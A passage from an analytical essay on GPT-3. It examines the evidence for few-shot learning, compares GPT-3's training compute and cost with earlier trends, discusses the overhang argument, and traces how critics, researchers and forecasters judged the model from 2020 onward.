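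Comparing the same scores as ratios removes most of the conflict. An equal fall in loss multiplies the probability of the right token by an equal factor. If examples lower the loss on an answer by 0.8, they make the right token about 2.2 times as likely, because e^0.8 is about 2.2. That would raise a small model from 4% to 9% and a larger one from 30% to 67%, gains of 5 and 37 points. On Natural Questions, examples multiplied the score by 2.2 at 1.3 billion parameters, 2.7 at 13 billion and 2.0 at 175 billion. By that measure, GPT-3 got no more out of its examples than the 1.3-billion-parameter model did, but it started from a higher score because it knew more answers.

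The match is only rough, because accuracy isn't the same as probability, and it doesn't hold on other tests. A factor that is the same for both models can't explain why examples lowered the small model's scores on LAMBADA and the analogies but raised GPT-3's. Solved exercises are also too rare in ordinary text to change an average over that text by much.

Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls faster over the course of a text in larger models, which appears to contradict the result that earlier text helps models of all sizes about equally. Both results could hold if large models get their extra advantage from the first few words and the text after that helps every model about equally.

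A model as small as GPT-2 can learn something new from its prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* found that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did this with artificial sequences. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is as large as GPT-2 but several years newer, so better training may explain part of its success.

### "Mostly absent" or already there

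The *AI Index 2021*, an annual report from Stanford University, described the behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. This description is fair for arithmetic and for tasks that compare two sentences, and fits the 4.4-point gain on classification that a straightforward test would have found. It is wrong for extracting information from a sentence, where GPT-2 with eight examples came close to a model almost nine times its size. It also does not account for translation and quiz questions, where the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained a lot from examples.

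In the discussion of his May 2020 post, nostalgebraist objected that the GPT-3 paper presented few-shot learning as a new capability that appeared properly only at the new scale. He wrote that he had already seen models of about 1.5 billion parameters do that kind of thing in real use, even if they did badly in contrived experiments. He thought such models know all sorts of things at small sizes and know them "less noisily" as they grow.

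His memory of GPT-2's successes is weak evidence by itself, since someone who plays with a model for months will remember its best outputs. But the film review results support him. GPT-2 could do the task with the best example orders, and much of what GPT-3 added on this task was consistency. That is a large improvement for users, who have no labelled test set for finding the best of 24 orders.

Noise doesn't fully explain GPT-2's low scores. Lu and colleagues also picked the four best orders of the prompt examples for each task by checking them against the correct answers. Even then, GPT-2 reached only 58.2% on RTE and 63.9% on CB, where always giving the most common answer scores 52.7% and 51.8%. GPT-3 averaged 70.8% and 75.1% over all the orders they tried. They suggest that no good prompt may exist for GPT-2 on these tasks. A better prompt might still be found, but the evidence so far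 suggests that the ability to compare two sentences from a few examples came with scale, as did reliable addition.

Those limits apply to prompting, and small models can do better with further training. Four months after GPT-3's release, Schick and Schütze (*It's Not Just Size That Matters*, 2020) matched GPT-3's SuperGLUE performance with models several orders of magnitude smaller. They rewrote each input as a fill-in-the-blank question that included a description of the task, then fine-tuned the models on a few examples. Using unlabelled text as well improved the results.

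"It's Not Just Size That Matters: Small Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners" shows that a model doesn't need to be as large as GPT-3 to do well on SuperGLUE from a handful of labelled examples. It isn't evidence that GPT-2 could learn in context, because the models were fine-tuned rather than only prompted.

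## A jump in spending or a jump in returns

Reliable addition and the ability to compare two sentences seem to have come with scale, and scale costs money. That suggests a simple account of GPT-3:

1. Each doubling of training compute improved the models about as much as earlier doublings had.
2. OpenAI's training run was much larger than earlier ones.
3. So if anything broke with the past, it was how much someone was willing to spend.

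The claim about returns fits the loss well, as the January 2020 trend continued to within about 2%. It is roughly true of TriviaQA, where the gain per doubling of model size barely changed. It is false for three-digit addition, where doublings above 6.7 billion parameters improved performance far more than earlier ones.

Constant returns in loss also don't guarantee constant returns in usefulness. Customers pay for a model only once it fails rarely enough to be worth using, and a steady improvement in loss can bring it to that point in a single step.

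### How large the run was

GPT-3's training compute follows from its size and the amount of text:

```
6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP
3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3,650 petaflop/s-days
```

A FLOP here is a single arithmetic operation. For each token, the model uses two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The same factor appears in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". The formula leaves out some of the operations used for attention, which are a small share of the total in a model this large.

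Whether 3.15 × 10²³ was a jump depends on what one compares it with.

### A jump among language models

| Model | Date | Parameters | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 times |
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3 times |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 times |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.3 times |

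The record parameter count grew about elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. At that pace, it would have been roughly 35 billion in late May 2020. GPT-3 was five times as large, a size the trend would have reached about eight months later.

A model with 35 billion parameters would fall between the two largest that OpenAI trained, so their scores can be used to estimate the effect of GPT-3's extra size. On TriviaQA with examples in the prompt, a straight line between the two, with size measured in doublings, gives about 63%, compared with GPT-3's 71%. For three-digit addition, the estimate depends on the curve drawn through the same two models. It is about 20% if accuracy itself follows a power law and about 37% under the exact-match formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, compared with GPT-3's 80%. The extra spending would then account for a modest gain on quiz questions and a large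 one in arithmetic, though nobody trained the 35-billion-parameter model that could confirm this.

The jump looks bigger in compute. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much as Turing-NLG, because it also trained on nearly twice as much text. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates for 123 notable machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022, and the training compute of the language models among them doubled every 4.8 months. The paper's fitted line implies about 10²² FLOP for May 2020. GPT-3 used some 30 times that much, a level the line reaches two years later. Part of that gap is normal, since the line follows the average notable language model and the largest one of its day should lie above it.

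### Hardly a jump among all AI systems

Game-playing programs had used compute on this scale before. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated that it took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. That comes to about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, a little under half of GPT-3's total.

Other estimates make the gap even smaller. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) put GPT-3's compute at only 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's. A calculation in the discussion of that post gives 2.02 × 10²³ FLOP, about two thirds of GPT-3's compute, for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II.

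GPT-3's training compute was far below the trend in "AI and Compute". OpenAI's "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Had that continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 used about twice as much.

Sevilla and colleagues think the earlier analysis mixed two trends. In their account, the compute used by most systems doubled about every six months throughout the 2010s. A separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a Go program, and compute in that group then grew more slowly. The table shows where GPT-3 falls relative to each trend, calculated from the published fits.

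| Trend | Doubling time | GPT-3 against the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the largest language models, 2019–20 | 3.4 months | 5 times above, 8 months early |
| Compute of all notable language models | 4.8 months | About 30 times above, 2 years early |
| Compute of very large AI systems since 2015 | 9.9 months | About 1.6 times above, 7 months early |
| "AI and Compute", continued from AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 months | Over 250 times below, more than 2 years late |

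The third row is the fairest comparison for a flagship project, but it is based on only 16 systems. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the very large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. Their compute estimates can also be off by a factor of two, which is more than GPT-3's distance from the line. The data include GPT-3 and several later models, so none of these fits is a forecast that someone could have made in 2020.

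Sevilla and colleagues attribute the very large systems to "a drastic departure in funding", but that departure came with AlphaGo, more than four years before GPT-3. In 2020, OpenAI gave a language model as much compute as DeepMind had been using for games.

### What it cost

In 2020, the most quoted estimate of GPT-3's training cost was $4.6 million. It comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li's overview for Lambda, a company that rents out chips for machine learning. Li assumed that OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips at 28 trillion operations per second, so training would take a single chip 355 years. At $1.50 an hour, the lowest price he could find, that comes to about $4.6 million.

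The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. OpenAI's rule of thumb in 2018 was that chips achieve about a third of their theoretical speed, which would triple Li's figure to about $14 million. But the V100 also has special circuits for the arithmetic that neural networks use, with a theoretical speed of 112 trillion operations per second. At a third of that speed, the estimate would be about $3.5 million.

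Li's figure also covers only one successful run. A 2022 reconstruction estimates that the final run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that the project's total compute cost $49 million, including trial and error and preliminary experiments.

GPT-3 may not have set a record for spending, though it was expensive for a single language model. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, and $10 million for Google's whole T5 project. These estimates come from different people using different methods, and Sevilla and colleagues call those for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar, and GPT-3 rough.

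OpenAI could afford to train GPT-3 because it had a rich partner in Microsoft, which announced a $1 billion investment in the company in July 2019. OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. In May 2020 Microsoft described a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs, the type of chip used to train these models. At the speed Li assumed, a machine of that size could train GPT-3 in about 13 days.

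### The overhang argument

In July 2020, Andy Jones argued that GPT-3's low cost meant AI might be in an "overhang", a period when people could build a far more powerful system but don't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. Once someone realises this, the improvement comes all at once.

Jones put the cost of GPT-3's compute at $5 million and guessed another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, so he argued that any of them could put $1 billion into a language model with 100 times GPT-3's compute. He thought they would want to, because he saw GPT-3 as the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value. He expected that within months it would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook.

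Jones also thought the price of compute could fall much further. He estimated that a petaflop/s-day cost about $1,000 on a V100, but would cost only $25 on consumer graphics cards running at their theoretical best. At that price, GPT-3's compute would have cost about $91,000. He treated this as a lower bound, and suspected that other bottlenecks had kept anyone from getting near it, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

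Parts of this argument predate GPT-3. In 2018, OpenAI pointed out that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, while the largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen similarly described GPT-3's scale as trivial by global standards.

However, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned that training runs would soon become unaffordable if they kept growing at the rate OpenAI had measured. Unless chips became much cheaper, tenfold yearly growth in compute would raise the cost of a $5 million run to $5 billion after three years and $5 trillion after six. An overhang can therefore pay for a jump or a few years of very fast growth, but it can't sustain that growth indefinitely.

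### Why money was not enough

Branwen argued that Google, which had invented the transformer, had not already trained such a model because the people who controlled its budget did not believe it would work. In his view, Google Brain, one of the company's research groups, was too focused on practical results to gamble on a much larger model. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, expected to reach human-level AI by designing and refining one component at a time. Neither group shared the confidence of OpenAI's researchers that the same model would keep improving as it was made larger.

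Doubt was reasonable before May 2020. The published scaling laws stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, and the formulas suggested that the trend might break down near GPT-3's compute. Approving the run meant betting several million dollars that the curve would continue for another two orders of magnitude. The GPT-3 paper made the next bet safer, but only for another one or two increases in scale. If people need to see the results of each run before they pay for a larger one, spending should rise in steps, and a company is unlikely to go straight to the limit of its budget.

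Training GPT-3 took engineering skill as well as money. Li calculated that its parameters would take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the largest chips he considered held 48. OpenAI had to split the model across many chips, both within layers and between them, and keep results moving from chip to chip. Sevilla and colleagues note that doing this efficiently is very hard and often takes a dedicated engineering team. Nvidia and Microsoft had trained models this way only in the nine months or so before GPT-3, so it is doubtful that a rich company could have built such a model in 2017, even though DeepMind had nearly enough compute.

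Jones acknowledged that chips could also run short and that manufacturers could not expand production within months. He estimated that GPT-3 needed about 1% of the data-centre chips Nvidia sold in a quarter. A run 100 times as large would then have taken a whole quarter's sales, and he expected several companies to attempt one.

### What companies spent afterwards

Jones was wrong about the timing. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the trend in record-setting training runs had reached only about 10²⁴ FLOP by early 2022, roughly three times GPT-3's compute. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. Sevilla and colleagues give several possible reasons for the slow growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building the computing systems, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret.

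Jones had reached a similar conclusion nine months after making the forecast. He said reality had fallen well short of his fears and he should have made more concrete predictions. He still thought companies could pay for far larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the money had been much harder than he expected.

Spending did eventually rise. Epoch AI, which several of Sevilla's co-authors helped to found, estimates that training GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 65 times as much as GPT-3. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. By 2026, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each planning several times the capital expenditure that Jones had counted in 2020.

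So he was right that much larger budgets were available. But training compute took just over five years to grow from GPT-3's level to Grok 4's, doubling about every six months, which is almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for deep learning in general since 2010. Companies used up the overhang at roughly the usual pace, with no sudden hundredfold jump.

### Living through a jump in spending

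The cause of a jump makes little immediate difference to people who use language models or compete with them. Suppose a team spent the spring of 2020 collecting labelled examples for a task that GPT-3 could do from a prompt in June. Most of that work would have lost its value whether OpenAI had discovered a better method or paid for a larger training run, even if loss had fallen smoothly as compute increased.

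GPT-3 was still ahead by months or a couple of years, depending on the trend, which is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. People who followed only language models had reason to think it came early, but DeepMind's game-playing programs from 2017 on had already included training runs of nearly this size.

The cause of the jump affects what to expect next. A jump in spending uses up part of a limited budget. At 2020 prices, three more hundredfold increases would have taken a $5 million run to $5 trillion, so such jumps have to slow down unless compute gets cheaper or revenue from the models covers the cost of their successors. A jump in returns doesn't face this limit, because a better method can improve the results of all later spending.

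A jump in spending can also give some warning. Before GPT-3 appeared, outsiders knew about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI and, for about a week, about the supercomputer. Together with the scaling laws, these facts were a reason to expect a much larger model soon, which nobody could have inferred from GPT-2's test scores alone. Neither fact implied that OpenAI would use the machine for a language model, or that the model would learn from examples in a prompt.

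## How researchers and critics judged GPT-3 in 2020

Most people who applied for access to OpenAI's API had to wait until at least July 2020. For about the first six weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, almost everyone who judged the model did so from a long list of benchmark scores. After that, people could try their own prompts or look at the outputs others had got.

### The first six weeks

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen writes that OpenAI published no blog post and that the GPT-3 paper met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022), written for the paper's second anniversary, he gives the consensus of the time as "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", the title of nostalgebraist's post.

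Branwen is probably right about the publicity, since GPT-3 at first got only a paper, while GPT-2 had also got a blog post. But the reception of nostalgebraist's post doesn't fit the claim of a consensus. nostalgebraist wrote it after a reader on Tumblr asked him how GPT-3 compared with GPT-2, and he took a harsh tone to head off the hype he expected. When he reposted it on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about advanced AI, a commenter noticed that it was drawing far more downvotes than his earlier posts. Another called the few-shot arithmetic "some of the most revolutionary results we've received this decade". LessWrong's readers aren't a sample of AI researchers, so the thread isn't enough to refute Branwen's claim about researchers, but it does show that some people were excited by the paper before they could use the model.

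nostalgebraist's complaint was mostly about the paper. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what a much bigger transformer could do when few people knew. By May 2020 several groups had built bigger ones, and in his view any of the last three large models deserved the name "GPT-3" as much as this one did. He had enjoyed GPT-2's benchmark scores the way one enjoys a child prodigy, for the gap between the performance and the preparation. Testing a far larger model on the same kind of benchmark, with examples to help it, seemed to him like boasting that a ten-year-old mathematician who has proved no new theorems can finish a school maths test in ten minutes.

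He also doubted that anyone would use few-shot prompting. In his own work, spending a few days preparing labelled examples beat anything he could do without them. With few-shot prompting, he would instead spend that time looking for a good prompt, and usually get a worse score from a model that needed far more computation. He was more impressed by the test with invented words, which resembles tests that linguists give to children, and couldn't understand why Brown and colleagues had tried it only a few times.

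dxu, the commenter who disputed his reading of the task plots, objected that he was confusing how useful a result is with how informative it is. A method can be impractical at 175 billion parameters and still be evidence about larger models. That seems right to me only if the trend is clear enough to extend, which was the very thing they disagreed about.

A third commenter had known about the earlier scaling results and was fairly confident that the trend would continue, but "didn't quite believe it, deep down". This commenter had suspected that some unknown catch would stop the trend. GPT-3 barely changed the argument for scaling, but it removed that suspicion.

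### The case for being impressed

Branwen and nostalgebraist agreed more than their titles suggest. Both saw GPT-3 as an old design made larger, thought the benchmarks missed what was interesting, and believed that poor prompts had held the scores down. Branwen added in a footnote that GPT-3 gets markedly better at five-digit addition if the user writes the numbers with commas, probably because of how the software splits digits into tokens.

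He concluded the opposite from these premises. If a dated design, trained in the simplest way on text alone, could already pick up tasks from a prompt, there was a lot of room for improvement. He called GPT-3 "scary" for this reason and because the scaling curves still weren't bending.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also has an argument for why predicting text should lead to anything like intelligence. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. Each of these lowers the loss a lot. What remains is rarer and harder, and it affects the loss less and less. Branwen's example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle:

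```
Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream
```

A model that chooses between "he" and "she" by coin toss has a loss one bit higher at that word than a model that always gets it right. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Any human reader would notice the error, but it barely changes the average. Mistakes in logic, or about who is alive in a story, are rarer and add even less to the average. Branwen infers that the last small improvements in loss are the ones that require reasoning, and that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand it.

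Branwen admits that this argument had never convinced him. It seemed like a magic trick, since many methods that could solve any problem in theory solve none in practice. He thought there might not be enough text, or that a model might use all its capacity on facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the process works at an affordable scale. But the argument doesn't establish how much reasoning comes with each further drop in loss, and Branwen says he doesn't know what a larger model would learn.

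Branwen was much harder on AI researchers. He asked those who still dismissed human-level AI whether they had predicted abilities like GPT-3's in writing, and which result would change their minds. The first question is fair, but nearly everyone would have to answer no. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted numerically where these abilities would appear, and he himself had expected the curves to bend.

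Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, responded with a joke, which Branwen quotes. Projecting GPT-3's progress forward, he said the ultimate answer was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". That number is about 2 to the power of 42, and "42" is a computer's answer to the meaning of life in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. People have quoted the line as an endorsement of scaling, but it works equally well as a joke about extrapolation.

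### July and the API

In July, discussion of GPT-3 shifted from its benchmark scores to samples of its output. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article in MIT Technology Review, begins with a tweet by Arram Sabeti, a San Francisco developer and artist, who wrote that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". The article presents the tweet as typical of social media that week. By late August, hundreds of media outlets had covered GPT-3. In February 2021, MIT Technology Review's *Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now* compared GPT-3's hold on the public's imagination to that of AlphaGo and of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

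GPT-3 hadn't improved since May, but people could now see it write and form an opinion without caring about benchmarks. The samples that spread were also selected, because users tend to post their best results and seldom mention how many attempts they threw away.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted on 19 July that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". He called the model impressive but said it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. In an essay for the philosophy blog Daily Nous at the end of July, the philosopher David Chalmers accepted that GPT-3 contained no major new technology, but still considered it one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever made. He thought it showed hints of general intelligence. Chalmers and nostalgebraist both saw GPT-3 as a scaled-up GPT-2, but they disagreed about whether that made it less interesting.

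The API did surprise nostalgebraist, who later wrote that it "blindsided" him. He had assumed that OpenAI used few-shot tests to study what a language model knows, and that nobody would seriously offer prompting as a way to get work done. He had misjudged why people were scaling up language models, though he was not surprised that the scaling continued.

### Grape juice and a table saw

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the most prominent critique, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review on 22 August. They argued that GPT-3 writes fluently without understanding what it writes about, and gave six examples of stories that it continued badly. In one, somebody with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued,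 "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

They explain the first failure by noting that, in stories, sentences about being unable to smell a drink and drinking it anyway often come before a poisoning, so GPT-3 predicted a death without working out whether the mixture was dangerous. Their full set of results fits this explanation well. In GPT-3's most probable continuations, the drinker went to hospital when the added ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died only when it was grape juice.

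They also thought that little had changed since GPT-2, which Marcus had criticised for the same weaknesses, and that "a hundred times more input data" had helped only a bit. The hundredfold increase was actually in the number of parameters. The filtered web text that made up most of GPT-3's data was about 14 times the size of WebText, GPT-2's training data.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 tests and count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, despite repeated requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. They published all of the results, but they call the totals "essentially meaningless" because of how they chose the prompts. They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version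 of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of how many they dropped.

That makes it impossible to say how often GPT-3 fails on questions like these, because the number of discarded successes is unknown. The game also differed from the model in the API. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, an online discussion, notes that outsiders didn't know what AI Dungeon did to the model's output, and that its players sometimes chose the wrong model and still called it GPT-3. The list contains some successes, which it wouldn't if the game and the API had always given the same answers.

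The list also weakens at least two of the six examples in the article. Marcus and Davis ran most prompts twice, once without randomness, so that GPT-3 always chose the most probable next token, and once with some randomness. The article's table saw example comes from the run without randomness. In the other run, GPT-3 continued that you would have to take the table apart, which they marked as a success. For a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the article used the run with randomness, which went off topic to the Cremation Association of North America. In the run without randomness, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also marked as a success. Readers of the article would see the better answers only if they followed the link to the full list.

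Some of the marks are debatable too. In one prompt, a diner who has no spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, he asks his neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt is already odd, so a good prediction of how the story continues should probably be odd as well.

Marcus and Davis expected the reply that a better prompt would get the right answer, and they give an example. When they introduced the grape juice story as a question about dangerous mixtures, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the two options, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They object that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong user put some of Marcus's earlier questions to GPT-3 in a prompt that introduced it as Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who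 answers clearly and correctly. GPT-3 handled all of them well, and the user concluded that Marcus was wrong and that GPT-3 had some common sense, though less than an adult.

Both sides have a point, because whether GPT-3's answers are reliable is a different question from whether it contains the knowledge at all. A model that needs the right wording is unreliable, and the paired runs show this even better than the article does. Failures with one wording, though, are weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. A single success is also weak evidence that it has the knowledge, since a coin toss would pick "safe" half the time, but a run of correct open-ended answers is harder to dismiss. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable than that it learned only "correlations between words, and nothing more".

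### Could text ever be enough?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, presented in July 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, whatever its size. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them, and the model's training data contains only the words.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a couple of sticks. The octopus has never connected the words to bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice. If some of its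 other replies seem sensible, that is because the person reading them supplies the meaning.

Branwen's argument about the last bits of loss implies the opposite. An octopus that failed on the bear message would be predicting badly, and it should improve with enough text and capacity. Branwen, Bender and Koller would agree that new situations are the real test, but they differ over what success would mean. Bender and Koller's conclusion follows from their definition of meaning, so no GPT-3 score could have settled the disagreement.

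Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) discusses GPT-3 in terms of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, talk without concern for whether it is true. Summers-Stay had told Marcus and Davis that GPT-3 was like an improvising actor who never breaks character, has only read about the world, and will fake whatever he doesn't know. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in October that some people had completely unrealistic expectations of such models. He compared scaling them up in pursuit of intelligence to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. Those planes might well set records, so his view was compatible with every benchmark gain in the GPT-3 paper.

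The same mixture of views appeared at a workshop that OpenAI and Stanford's AI institute held in October 2020 for researchers from computer science, philosophy, linguistics and other fields. Alex Tamkin, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli summarised it in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), without naming who said what. Participants were surprised that such abilities came from simply adding data and computing power. One said the steady improvement with size resembled a law of physics. Participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language and whether that mattered for what people could do with it.

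### What they thought later

nostalgebraist set out his position at length in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft, signed nost (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. By then he thought most people were either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. He breaks the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
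2. The loss may fall all the way to the point where only true randomness remains.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models get smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter soon.

He accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. He thought the big advance had come with the smallest of the new models, and that larger ones mostly made the same abilities more dependable. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", able to automate routine language work without being smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't.

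His main reason is that prompting measures ability badly. A hungry mouse has a motive to solve a maze, but a language model is trained only to predict how a text continues. Many texts contain mistakes, so a wrong answer may be a good prediction. A larger model may also get a higher few-shot score because it is better at recognizing the task. This objection makes the failures Marcus and Davis reported as hard to interpret as the successes OpenAI reported.

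He also pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 scored only about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. He first wrote that no one knew whether GPT-3 could do far more than its few-shot scores indicated or the extra size had helped very little. Before publishing, he added a correction after learning of a method that tunes the prompt automatically and makes GPT-style models competitive with BERTs of similar size. He knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

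In a review of his May 2020 post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism. He still thought that calling few-shot prompting a form of learning had confused people, and that matching BERT with 175 billion parameters was an underwhelming result. But he took back his remark that this was about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine, because it was worth knowing what happens when a model is made that much larger, even if nothing new does. He also admitted treating it as settled, when it clearly wasn't, that large transformers are basically like small ones. This overconfidence was part of the reason he hadn't been surprised.

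Marcus and Davis changed their minds less. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of their failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied that someone who retests only the failures can find improvement but never decline. They ran 80 of their prompts on the newer model and marked 50% as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. They acknowledged that the bizarre answers had become much rarer and the remaining errors subtler, but the newer model failed a sum about frogs on a log that the older one had got right.

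Their objection to Alexander is sound, but it also applies to their own prompts, which they had selected in 2020 because a version of GPT-3 failed on them. The five-point gain is too small to interpret, because the expected error in the difference is about seven points with samples of this size, before allowing for changes in how strictly they marked. In 2020 they accepted a story in which a paper napkin disintegrated in the lemonade and left sugar on the narrator's hands, but in 2022 they rejected one in which the napkin fell apart and got all over the narrator's shirt.

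Another problem with retesting published prompts is that a developer may have seen them. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reports that GPT-3 had invented various explanations when asked about absurd correlations with Donald Trump's tweets. Later, the same question always got the same sensible answer, that there was no known reason. The title suggests that OpenAI tampered with the results, but a newer model with better training could also have produced the change.

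In May 2022, Branwen judged that the curves had still not bent. He writes that researchers first scorned GPT-3, then within half a year were explaining that they had predicted it all along, and by 2022 found it too obvious to be interesting. He gives no names or quotations, so this is hard to check, but few of the people who had called GPT-3 unsurprising had recorded a prediction that anyone could compare with the results.

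Gwern's own forecasts from that month were mixed. He expected models of GPT-3's type to stop growing in parameter count, and he thought large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. In notes added in 2025, he calls the second forecast his most important mistake. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity pushed the other companies into releasing their own models. He writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat improved GPT-3 would be with a more convenient web page.

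## How forecasters changed their estimates

Few people in 2020 gave probability estimates for both before and after they saw GPT-3's results, which would have been more specific than calling the results obvious or astonishing afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, gave both in the discussion under nostalgebraist's May 2020 post. He was the commenter who had suspected that some unknown catch would stop the scaling trend.

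Kokotajlo wrote that the GPT-3 paper had perhaps raised his confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up. His confidence that the world was within five years of "some sort of transformative AI" rose from about 20% to 30%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He recalled the earlier figures after seeing the results, so hindsight may have affected them.

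Percentage points are a poor measure of how strong his evidence was. Odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false, work better, because a piece of evidence multiplies them by the same factor wherever they start:

```
Scaling works:       from 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5   to 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9      factor 6
Within five years:   from 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25  to 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43   factor 1.7
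```

The factor of 6 means that Kokotajlo thought results like GPT-3's were six times as likely if scaling works than if it doesn't. He thought they were only 1.7 times as likely if transformative AI was less than five years away than if it was further away, so he treated GPT-3 as strong evidence that scaling works but weak evidence that transformative AI was close.

The second update may follow entirely from the first. If transformative AI could not arrive within five years unless scaling worked, his estimates imply a one in three chance that it would arrive by then if scaling did work, both before GPT-3 (0.20 ÷ 0.60) and after (0.30 ÷ 0.90). On that assumption, he had become surer that models would keep improving without changing his mind about what the improvement would lead to. The match is exact partly because he used round numbers.

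His figures also imply that he had given the results a probability of at most 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or two in three, even if scaling was certain to produce them. That is consistent with either mild surprise or shock. He said that his probabilities hadn't changed much but that the paper had "changed my gut".

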